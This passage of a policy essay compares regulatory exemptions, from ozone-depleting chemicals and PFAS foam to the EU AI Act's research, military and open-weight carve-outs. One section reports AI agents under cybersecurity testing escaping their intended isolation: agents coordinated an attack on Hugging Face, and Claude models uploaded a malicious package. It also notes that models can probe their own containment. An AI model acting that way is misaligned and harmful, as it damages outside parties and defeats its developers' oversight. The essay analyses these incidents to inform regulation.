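In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/5*, governments gave two main reasons for the indefinite extension. Laboratories used very little, and removing tests one at a time took more effort than the environmental benefit justified. The governments put global use at less than 160 tonnes over the previous four years, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's figure of 151 tonnes produced in 2016 alone. They may have meant less than 160 tonnes a year.

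The United States followed in August 2021 with a final rule, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021). The agency added that many official test methods still required small amounts of the chemicals and could take years to replace. It had received two public comments on the change, both in favour.

### Whether the laboratory exemption is still justified

Laboratories use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, which supports the exemption. Weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone, American laboratory use peaked at 55 tonnes in 2004, then fell 92 percent to 4.4 tonnes in 2018 and to 4.2 tonnes in 2019. About 1,000 laboratories accounted for the 2018 total, an average of 4.4 kilograms each.

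Removing tests from the exemption probably explains little of this fall. The EPA had written the 1999 removal of three tests into American rules by February 2002, two years before use peaked. The agency infers that many laboratories switched to alternatives even though the law did not require them to.

Governments later extended the exemption to HCFCs, but the original reason applied to them too. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/8* cites the panel's finding that laboratories would still need HCFCs after 2020. The tests that the panel listed in 2009 are a clearer case of persistence, because governments kept exempting them after learning that alternatives existed.

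However, dropping the deadline also removed a reason for the organizations that write test methods to replace the remaining ones, and few people stand to profit from redesigning a test that uses a few millilitres of solvent. Some of these tests may therefore stay in use for decades.

Even so, the indefinite extension was reasonable, because the amounts are tiny and governments kept the means to notice if that changed. An exemption without an expiry date is much less risky when someone has to keep measuring what it covers. Here, the Secretariat must report trends in laboratory use every year, and the panel must report on alternatives every four years, or sooner if it finds a chance for significant cuts.

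### The assumptions behind the feedstock exclusion

The feedstock exclusion never had a deadline. The treaty's definition of "production" leaves out any amount entirely used as feedstock, so countries can make unlimited amounts for that purpose. They must report how much they make and use, but not how much escapes.

In the early 1990s the panel estimated that well-designed, well-managed plants lost about 0.5 percent of production. It also expected feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. The main feedstock at the time was carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers used to make two refrigerants that countries were about to phase out.

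Companies also seemed to have a financial reason to prevent leaks. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) quotes the atmospheric scientist Luke Western, who said people believed that companies with leaks "would essentially be leaking their profits". But a company that stops a leak saves only the value of the lost chemical, since it pays nothing for damage to the ozone layer. Governments also relied on the 0.5 percent figure as if it described all plants, although it was an estimate for good plants.

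Both predictions were wrong. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical losses at 3.6 percent of production and found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, or about 4 percent a year. Manufacturers now use feedstocks to make non-stick coatings, insecticides and a plastic for electric-car batteries. Some of the growth comes from the treaty's own success, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make the refrigerants replacing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

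Losses of 3.6 percent are 7.2 times the assumed rate of 0.5 percent, and use in 2024 was 2.63 times its level in 2000. These errors multiply, so emissions would be about 19 times what an official in 2000 would have predicted from the assumed rate and constant use. This comparison is by weight, and it overstates the extra damage to the ozone layer because HCFC-22, one of the fastest-growing feedstocks, destroys only a twentieth as much ozone per tonne as carbon tetrachloride.

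Laboratory production is tiny compared with production for feedstock. Countries reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, about 4,000 times what the world produced for laboratories in 2016. Most of the 2024 total was presumably feedstock, since Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, told Winn that production for other purposes has "pretty much ceased".

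### How scientists detected the leaks

Scientists discovered the problem by measuring the air. Two monitoring networks track these gases at remote sites from Greenland to the South Pole. Researchers then calculate the emissions that would produce the measured concentrations, using a model of how air moves and how quickly each gas breaks down.

Carbon tetrachloride stood out because several tens of thousands of tonnes a year continued to reach the atmosphere after the global ban on uses that release it took effect in 2010. Feedstock losses of 0.5 percent could not explain this, even after researchers added emissions from old landfills and from factories that make the plastic PVC, where carbon tetrachloride forms as a by-product. They eventually raised their estimate of losses to 4.3 percent, with 2 percentage points from making the chemical and 2.3 from using it.

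For other feedstocks, researchers compared measured emissions with reported production and estimated losses of 2 to 4 percent. A separate estimate, which added up losses at each stage, came to 3.6 percent: 2.5 points from production, 0.5 from distribution and 0.6 from conversion into the final product. Because the two methods agree, the higher figure is fairly convincing as an average, though individual plants may leak far less or far more.

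### The seven-year delay

Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 in three scenarios: current loss rates continue, losses fall to 0.5 percent from 2024, or losses fall to zero. They assumed different growth rates for each chemical. Production of carbon tetrachloride, for example, grows by 4 percent a year until 2034 and then stays level.

They then calculated when the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would return to its 1980 level, the usual benchmark for recovery. The table gives emissions as the amount of CFC-11, a standard reference chemical, that would do the same damage to ozone. The 2024 figure was 90,000 tonnes.

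| | Current losses continue | Losses of 0.5% | No losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2050, tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent | 63,000 (55,000–75,000) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Return to the 1980 level | 2073 (2072–2077) | 2066 | 2065 |

The seven-year delay, from 2066 to 2073, has a range of 6 to 11 years. The researchers varied production growth rates but kept each chemical's loss rate fixed, so the range seems to reflect uncertainty about future production, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. If production kept growing until 2050 as fast as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. The researchers also assumed that halon-1301, a powerful ozone destroyer used to make an insecticide, leaks at 3.6 percent. If the rate is 26 percent, as the treaty's panel has suggested, recovery would take four years longer. The delay could also be shorter if demand for the new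 refrigerants is lower than expected or plants improve.

Cutting feedstock losses to 0.5 percent, the rate originally assumed, would bring recovery within a year of the date that zero losses would achieve. Governments could therefore get most of the benefit without banning feedstock use by adding a limit on leaks, which the treaty has never had.

### Why governments have not limited the leaks

Governments have urged each other to minimize feedstock emissions since the early 1990s. In 2024, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/5* repeated the request and invited countries to describe their controls, but it set no limits.

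A proposal to gather more information failed in November 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), some delegates objected to the burden of supplying emissions data. One also questioned the proposal's purpose because the treaty already exempts feedstock. That argument is circular, because the data would help governments judge whether the exemption is still justified. Supporters agreed to drop the invitation to submit data on emissions from particular processes, but the talks ended without a decision.

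The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, named India and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents in *New scientific study shows it's time to close the Montreal Protocol's feedstock loophole*. The group says it first raised the issue in 2010. Governments have been more willing to act on a related gas, HFC-23, which is a by-product of making HCFC-22. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 they encouraged countries to share measurements of it.

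This exclusion has clearly persisted by the measures used for other exemptions. The volume is growing, and the two factual claims that justified the exclusion are no longer true.

### Research exemptions in AI law

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models meant solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts work on any system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service.

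Neither article sets a size limit. Article 2(8) can cover both a student's experimental model and a company's largest training run, so the argument that research involves only small amounts supports only part of the exemption. For the largest models, legislators have to rely on containment.

The AI Act also has no equivalent of the three-litre cylinder or the yearly tonnage figures. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, so regulators cannot easily tell how many systems are exempt or whether the number is growing. Constantino and van der Linden are concerned that developers may misuse the research exemption, but this would be hard to confirm or rule out.

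The RAISE Act's exemption for academic research in New York probably relieves almost no one of the act's requirements at present, because few universities could afford to train a model above its computing threshold. The exemption could matter more if computing becomes much cheaper. It does not cover research at private companies, which develop most frontier models.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

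Suppose a company finishes training a model and its engineers use it to write software for six months before release. The AI Act's text supports more than one reading, so it is disputed whether the Act applies during those months.

One argument for exemption is that most duties for general-purpose models are triggered by placing the model on the EU market, and a model that only the company's staff can use has arguably not reached any market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One recital says that the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model when the provider uses it only for internal processes.

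But that recital applies only if the internal processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products arguably fails the first condition. The Act also treats a complete AI system, such as a coding assistant built on a model, differently from the model itself. A provider that supplies a system for its own use puts it into service, which would end the exemption under Article 2(8). Article 2(6) would not apply either, because writing commercial software is not purely scientific research.

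The text therefore seems to exempt experiments on an unreleased model, but it gives much less support for exempting the model's everyday commercial use. AI research done by the model is the hardest case, because the activity is research but its result may be the company's next product.

A ruling that the Act covers internal use might have only a limited effect. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so few of the duties for systems would apply to it. The Act also refers to own use "in the Union", and many of the largest developers are based in the United States.

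### When models under test reached outside systems

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it makes most sense if the tests it does cover stay inside a laboratory or simulation. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

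Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

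Such accidents probably do not end the exemption in Article 2(8). The Act defines real-world testing partly by its aim of gathering data on a system outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer that meant to run a simulation and connected it to the internet by mistake has arguably not carried out a real-world test.

These incidents are weak evidence about how often ordinary tests lead to escapes. In a cybersecurity test, developers ask a model to attack computers, so a failed barrier is more dangerous than it would be in a translation test. Calculating an escape rate would also require counting the tests that ended safely. Even a very low rate can produce regular escapes if developers run enough tests. A developer that runs 10,000 tests a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape, should expect one escape a year, or ten if it runs ten times as many tests with the same precautions.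 Volume also mattered for feedstocks, where the forecast was wrong partly because officials misjudged it.

AI is harder to contain than chemicals in at least two ways. A capable model, unlike a gas, can search for gaps in its containment, so the leakage rate may rise as models improve. Leaks are also harder to detect reliably. Any scientist can sample the atmosphere for leaked gases, but the evidence of a model's escape is mostly in the records of the developer and the victim, so outsiders usually learn of it only if one of them discloses it.

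Developers have commercial reasons to contain their models, as chemical companies do to contain feedstock. The incentive is strongest for protecting the weights, because competitors would like to have them. It is weaker for controlling a model's actions, because other people suffer much of the harm when a model breaks into their computers.

### Duties that apply before release

Some duties in AI law apply to unreleased models despite these exemptions. An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, even if training has not ended. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its release. How far this binds a company that never releases the model depends on how the dispute over internal use is resolved. The exemption in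 Article 2(8) still requires developers to follow other EU law during testing, including rules on data protection and computer crime.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large developer's safety framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must also submit summaries of internal-use risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. New York's act imposes similar duties.

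California's SB 53 leaves a wide gap in the duty to report incidents. A developer must report the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model uses deception to defeat its developer's controls, the developer must report it when the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody and deceives nobody would probably fit none of these categories. On Anthropic's account, its four incidents match that description, so SB 53 probably did not require the company to report them.

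### The case for exempting researchers

A rule that required proof of safety before any testing would be self-defeating, because most of that proof comes from tests. Researchers sometimes have to build a model that deceives or attacks to learn how to detect and prevent that behaviour. If every such experiment needed a conformity assessment, developers would probably run fewer of them and learn about the dangers later, perhaps when the public reported them.

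Academic researchers also have little money for compliance and usually no product they could sell to cover it. Much of the value of their findings goes to other people, so even a modest cost could stop work that is worthwhile for society. Developers would have a reason to refuse independent evaluators access to an unreleased model if granting it counted as deployment. California avoids this problem by excluding such access from its definition of deployment.

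These are strong arguments against applying product rules to experiments, but they do not justify exempting researchers from every duty. Chemists kept their exemption while accepting limits on container size, and their suppliers still have to keep records. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short report whenever a model under test reaches an outside system, whether or not it does harm. A university that tests small models offline would almost never have to file one. If the largest developers also reported how many tests they run each year, regulators could calculate a leakage rate before testing grows much further.

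## Exemptions for defence and national security

Laboratories are still exempt from the ozone rules, and regulators track how much of the restricted chemicals they use. Armed forces often have reasons to keep such figures secret, so it is harder to tell whether a defence exemption is still justified. This makes it important whether the law excludes a whole military sector or requires a named official to sign a waiver. The American military has both kinds of exemption for one firefighting foam.

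### One foam, two exemptions

The Pentagon has used aqueous film-forming foam since the 1970s to put out jet fuel fires, according to Waste Dive. The foam contains PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals linked to cancer, thyroid disease and liver damage. In its defence act for 2020, Congress told the Navy to publish a specification for a fluorine-free foam by January 2023. It also barred the Pentagon from buying PFAS foam after 1 October 2023, as the Department of Defense's *AFFF Technologies Replacement and Alternatives Briefing* (2022) explains. A ban on using the foam at bases was to follow in October 2024, but the Secretary of Defense could waive it up to twice, for a year each time.

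To waive the ban, the secretary must certify that the waiver is necessary, give Congress 60 days' notice, and supply a timetable, spending figures and a list of the equipment that still needs the old foam. The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, reported that the second waiver postponed the ban to 1 October 2026.

Although that should have been the last postponement, the defence act for 2026 moved the start of the ban on PFAS foam to October 2026 and allowed two more waivers, to 2027 and 2028. The bill also let the Pentagon keep buying the foam for years more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Defense Policy Bill Demands PFAS Cleanup Strategy, Transparency* (2025). The campaign group EWG objected in *Congress opens door to more ‘forever chemicals’ contamination at military bases* (2025) that this would raise clean-up costs, after the Pentagon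 had already spent tens of millions of dollars on fluorine-free foam.

In 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it needed at least another year, according to ABC News' *Many fire departments face challenges with new, safer firefighting foams* (2026). A one-year waiver under the amended law postpones the ban until 1 October 2027, three years after the original date.

No fluorine-free foam had qualified for military use when Congress passed the ban, but six had by September 2025, so the delay now comes mostly from the difficulty of switching to them. In 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the new foams could not withstand certain temperatures, that some firefighting systems could not use them without changes, and that initial estimates put the cost of the transition above $2.1 billion. Civilian fire departments told ABC News that the new foams need more training and can take longer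 to put out a fire.

By the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had converted 86 percent of its fire engines and other non-tactical vehicles to the new foams, but only about 20 percent of its roughly 1,000 facilities. It had converted about 75 facilities a year in the 32 months since the Navy's deadline for the new specification, and would need to convert about 270 a year to finish by October 2028. The pace will probably increase, because part of the early months was spent qualifying the foams. The 20 percent figure depends on which facilities the Pentagon counts, since GAO put the total at about 1,500 in 2024.

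Vehicles were much further along than buildings, but the second waiver covered both. A narrower waiver could have let the ban take effect for most vehicles. Even so, the waivers have made the delay visible. The Department of Defense's *PFAS Task Force* page lists a briefing for each of the first two waivers, and the Pentagon must report any use or spill of more than 10 gallons of concentrate within 48 hours.

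The ban covers only land, so it exempts ships. Navy ships still use the foam, mainly because no alternative meets the military's specifications for shipboard use. In 1999 the EPA estimated that ships discharged about 722,500 gallons of foam mixed with seawater a year. The lack of a substitute may be a good reason for the exemption, but the ban sets no date for reviewing that reason and doesn't require any official to certify that it still holds.

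### Presidential exemptions for waste and air pollution

American waste law lets the president exempt a federal facility for up to a year if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the country. The president can renew the exemption by making a new finding. In 1994, former workers at the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued, alleging that hazardous waste had been burned there in open pits. The EPA inspected the site, and a judge ruled that the government had to disclose the results unless the president exempted the site. Bill Clinton exempted it in September 1995, and presidents of both parties renewed the exemption every year for at least two decades.

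The exemption lifts waste rules only where they would require the government to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The site must still follow all other waste rules. The public can see who signed each renewal in the Federal Register, but does not have access to the inspectors' findings.

An exemption that must be signed every year isn't necessarily reconsidered every year. If the chance of renewal each year were 90 percent, 20 renewals in a row would happen only about one time in eight (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12), so the true chance was probably higher, at least in this famous case.

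The Clean Air Act gives the president a similar power to exempt plants from toxic air pollution standards, for two years at a time. The president must find both that the technology to meet a standard is not available and that an exemption is in the interests of national security. The power covers any industrial plant, not just military ones.

No president used the Clean Air Act's national security exemption for hazardous air pollutants until 2025, when the EPA invited companies to apply by e-mail. President Trump then exempted well over 100 civilian sites, including coal-fired power plants, chemical plants, and factories that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The proclamations tied national security to a reliable electricity supply and to domestic production of chemicals and medical supplies. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the technology needed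 to comply was available.

Congress set two conditions and a time limit but left "national security" undefined. Almost any important industry can meet a broad definition, so the finding about technology has to be the main limit on the exemption. Outsiders can check that finding more easily, since they can look for similar plants that already meet the standard.

### European and treaty exemptions

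REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, lets member states exempt particular substances "in specific cases" where defence requires it, but does not exclude the defence sector as a whole. It sets no maximum length for these exemptions and does not require governments to publish them. Without a public count, outsiders cannot tell whether the volume of exempt chemicals is rising or falling. In 2015 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct through the European Defence Agency to make their exemption procedures more consistent.

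Russia had to be more open about CFC-113, an ozone-depleting solvent that its aerospace industry used for cleaning. Under the Montreal Protocol, it had to nominate the use as essential and persuade the other members that no feasible alternative existed. They approved the exemption for 2007 and repeatedly renewed it. The last approval listed in UNEP's *Essential uses* is Decision XXVI/3, which governments adopted in November 2014 to cover 2015, so the exemption seems to have stopped at the end of that year.

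| Exemption | Who decides | How long it lasts | What the public can see | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFAS foam at US bases | Secretary of Defense, after notice to Congress | One year, at most twice before Congress reset the limit | Progress reports and briefings | No |
| PFAS foam on US Navy ships | Congress, by limiting the ban to land | No end date | The ban requires no reports on ships | No |
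| REACH defence exemptions | Each EU member state | No limit in REACH | REACH requires no publication | Varies, with no public count |
| Groom Lake | President | One year, renewable | The exemption, but not the waste data | Not in its first two decades |
| Toxic air pollution | President | Two years, renewable | Names of plants and stated reasons | Not yet; granted in 2025 |
| CFC-113 in Russian aerospace | Members of the Montreal Protocol | One year, renewable | Each decision | Yes, apparently after 2015 |
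| Military AI in the EU | EU legislators, in the AI Act | No end date | The Act requires no publication | No |

Only the CFC-113 exemption has clearly ended, and it is the only one for which the user had to persuade other governments. That requirement probably helped end it, but one case is weak evidence, and much of the aerospace industry is civilian.

### What "exclusively" military means in the AI Act

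Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it, so it covers a private contractor's targeting software but not software that an army lends to the police for crowd control.

The Act applies to a system that a company sells for both military and police use. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that such companies will have to develop two versions, one compliant and one not. They could instead sell the compliant version to both customers, which would often be cheaper. Under the Act's recitals, an army's use of a civilian product for defence falls outside the Act.

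Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model to the public therefore still has the ordinary duties for that model, even if an army also buys it.

National security is harder to identify than military use. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes national security, which involves a serious threat that is present or foreseeable, from public security, which covers the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply this distinction in advance. An agency might buy a facial-recognition system during a terrorist emergency and still use it three years later, and nothing in the Act determines when its purpose changed.

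### When a military system moves into civilian use

According to the recitals, the Act applies if someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies. Constantino and van der Linden expect many such systems to count as high-risk and so need a full conformity assessment. They also ask what guarantees that this will happen.

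Even if the assessment does happen, it comes late. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argued that by then regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. Developers may have used classified data that they cannot show to a civilian assessor. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is governed by defence buyers' procurement, certification and operational standards, which are mandatory in practice. Those standards could help with reliability, but they may not test for what matters in civilian use. For example, a system that works well at a military checkpoint could still produce too many false matches in a railway station.

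The EU also funds some of this technology through the European Defence Fund, which supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for situations where military data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on managing cyberattacks against military networks. Companies in both projects also develop technology with civilian uses. HENSOLDT, a company in FaRADAI, told Besliu that it had not deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But no EU institution has the authority to track these systems after the projects end.

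Moving a military AI system to civilian use legally ends its exemption, just as a major modification ends an old coal plant's. In practice, the exemption ends only if someone notices the change. A police force that borrows a military system is responsible for making it comply, but also has the most to lose by reporting that it doesn't.

### Whether the exclusion conflicts with EU case law

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the 2020 case on stored telecommunications data, the Court of Justice limited the national-security exception to what the state does itself. EU law still applies when a government makes private companies process data for it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, however, excludes military and security AI "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou argues that this may contradict the court's reading of the EU treaties, which outrank regulations such as the AI Act.

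The dispute is about whether the treaties require the EU to regulate private suppliers or only allow it to. In the 2020 case, governments were trying to escape a directive that already covered telecommunications companies, whereas legislators excluded military systems from the AI Act from the start. A court could find that legislators had the power to regulate private suppliers but no duty to use it. The 2020 judgment therefore seems a better argument for reading the exclusion narrowly than for striking it down.

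The judgment has a more immediate effect on data protection. EU privacy law also excludes national security, but under the judgment it still applies when private companies process personal data for the state. A company that supplies facial recognition to an intelligence agency may therefore have duties under privacy law even though it has none under the AI Act. Privacy law offers much less protection when a weapon that uses no personal data mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

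### The Council of Europe convention and American practice

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with more members than the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Like the AI Act, it excludes national defence entirely, but it treats national security differently. A government need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects human-rights law and democratic institutions. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that exempted only "essential" national security interests. The final text dropped that word, which widened the exemption.

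The United States has no general AI law that could exempt the military, so the main controls come from the Pentagon's own rules and from yearly defence acts. Under a Pentagon directive revised in January 2023, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This arrangement is closer to the foam waiver than to the EU's exclusion, because someone has to take responsibility for skipping the review. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

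Congress has added some requirements. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). Such standards can make a system harder to steal or sabotage, but meeting them does not show whether it identifies targets correctly.

### What outsiders know about the Maven targeting system

Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers both events.

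The cause of the school strike is disputed. Journalists citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

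Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). A developer that cannot find out how a customer used its model cannot correct a fault that appears only in combat.

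A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That pace is suggestive, but it does not establish how long anyone spent checking the school, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them weeks earlier. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, how old its images were, who saw the warnings and how long the reviewers had. Those with security clearances could examine all of this without publishing it.

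### The case for exempting defence

Military secrecy has a purpose. Publishing a targeting system's weaknesses would help an enemy deceive it, and even the number of systems in use could reveal a country's plans. An army under attack may also need to change its software in hours, while a conformity assessment can take months. Constantino and van der Linden also acknowledge an argument that AI could improve military decisions, which would make it irresponsible not to use it.

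Armed forces also answer to their own institutions and rules, including military courts, parliamentary committees and the laws of war. Constantino and van der Linden cite Dutch intelligence law, which already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. If a national law achieves the same result as the AI Act, applying both would mostly add paperwork.

These arguments justify different exemptions. Secrecy is a reason to withhold test results, but not to skip the tests. The Groom Lake exemption, for example, covers disclosure and leaves the site's other duties in place. Urgency supports a short waiver that someone can sign quickly, rather than a permanent exclusion that also covers software an army spends ten years developing.

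The argument from separate accountability depends on how well each country's system works. Dutch law does not bind the intelligence services of other member states, and Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as an example of governments invoking national security to avoid scrutiny. The laws of war apply to every army, but courts usually enforce them years after the harm, if at all.

### Internal controls that could replace the exempted duties

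Independent testing could replace much of a conformity assessment if the testers do not report to the programme's managers. The Pentagon has such an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half. Congress had created the office by statute, but that did not protect its capacity, so a law that relies on internal testers should guarantee their staffing and access to data.

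The foam rules could be a model for reporting AI accidents. Commanders could be required to tell an inspector outside the chain of command within 48 hours when an AI system may have contributed to an unintended attack. The reports could stay classified, and the inspector could publish a yearly count for each broad type of incident. The counts would show whether such failures were becoming more common, though they would not satisfy everyone who wants to know what happened in Minab.

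National parliaments could apply the AI Act's testing and record-keeping duties to their own armed forces and let a minister waive them for one system, for one year, by giving written reasons to a committee. The foam waiver covered fire engines along with buildings, so a delay in one programme excused all the others. Requiring the minister to list the systems covered would prevent this. Neither the EU treaties nor the case law rules out such a law, since each country would be regulating its own military.

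The EU could deal with the move to civilian use without regulating armies. As a condition of European Defence Fund money, it could require developers to keep records of training data, tests and design changes in a form that a cleared assessor could later inspect. This would add a small cost during development. If a police force later wanted to use the system, the assessor would have evidence that would be difficult or impossible to reconstruct at that stage.

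## Exemptions for open-weight models

A developer cannot switch off a model once others have downloaded its weights, unlike an army, which can switch off an AI system when its legal exemption ends. The EU nevertheless exempts many open-weight models from some documentation duties, and in 2026 the White House left American ones out of a plan for testing new models. If governments later end these exemptions, the change will affect new releases but not the copies people already hold.

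### What the EU AI Act exempts

The AI Act has one exemption for open-source systems, meaning complete products such as chatbots, and another for the general-purpose models inside them.

As Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains, Article 2(12) exempts AI systems with a free and open-source licence from the whole Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans some practices, and Article 50 sets transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate synthetic content. An open-source recruitment tool, as a high-risk system, therefore has the same duties as a commercial one. Most other systems have few duties under the Act, so the exemption removes far fewer than it appears to.

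Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists the exemption in Article 25(4). Suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, do not have to sign a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system that uses them.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from only the first two, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU providers of these models from appointing a representative in the EU.

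### Which models qualify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the licence and publication conditions, and add that the developer can't charge anyone to obtain, use, modify or redistribute the model. The table gives examples from the guidelines.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Not compatible |
|---|---|---|
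| Licence | Requiring credit; requiring the same licence for redistributed copies; proportionate safety restrictions | Research-only use; a ban on redistribution; an extra licence above a set number of users |
| Payment | Optional paid support or premium versions | Charging commercial users; offering the model only on a site that charges or carries paid advertising |
| Publication | Keeping the training data private | Withholding the weights, the architecture or information on how to use the model |

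Some well-known open-weight models do not meet these conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

### How systemic risk removes the exemption

The model exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt such a model from the Act. Its provider has the same extra duties as the provider of a closed model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

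A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold takes on these duties immediately and keeps them while the Commission considers any objection. The provider cannot avoid the classification by promising safeguards. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold, the duties start on the day it notifies the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

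Designation works less well for open models than for closed ones. If the Commission designates an open model six months after release, the provider can publish a safer version, but it can't change the copies other people hold. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, which would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise. The developer of an open-weight model above the compute threshold could therefore argue that its model is too far behind the most advanced ones to have high-impact capabilities. This could exempt the developer from the extra duties even though the model can do as much harm as a leading model could a year earlier.

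### How American rules treat open weights

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not exempt open-weight models. In California, publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so the developer must publish the same report as the developer of a closed model. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but this duty no longer covers weights once they are published.

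On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government tests of new models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The plan covers only closed American models with leading cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). A June executive order lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release.

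Xinhua also reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. Such a review would come too late to stop the spread of a model that is already public, but it could still be useful before the next release.

The federal government has been stricter about Chinese open-weight models. It had not banned them by mid-October 2026, but it was restricting them through procurement bans and other targeted measures (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). These measures depend on where a model comes from, so they would not make an American developer test a dangerous model before publishing it.

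### Whether public inspection can replace documentation

The EU justifies its exemption for open-weight models partly on the grounds that a developer is already transparent enough if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use.

A model's weights do not show how the developer trained or tested it, which the exempted documentation would cover. Developers seldom publish all of this information voluntarily. Mozilla, which supports open models, covers 16 notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None of them includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Commission accepts that an open release may reveal little about training data, which is why developers must still publish a summary of that data.

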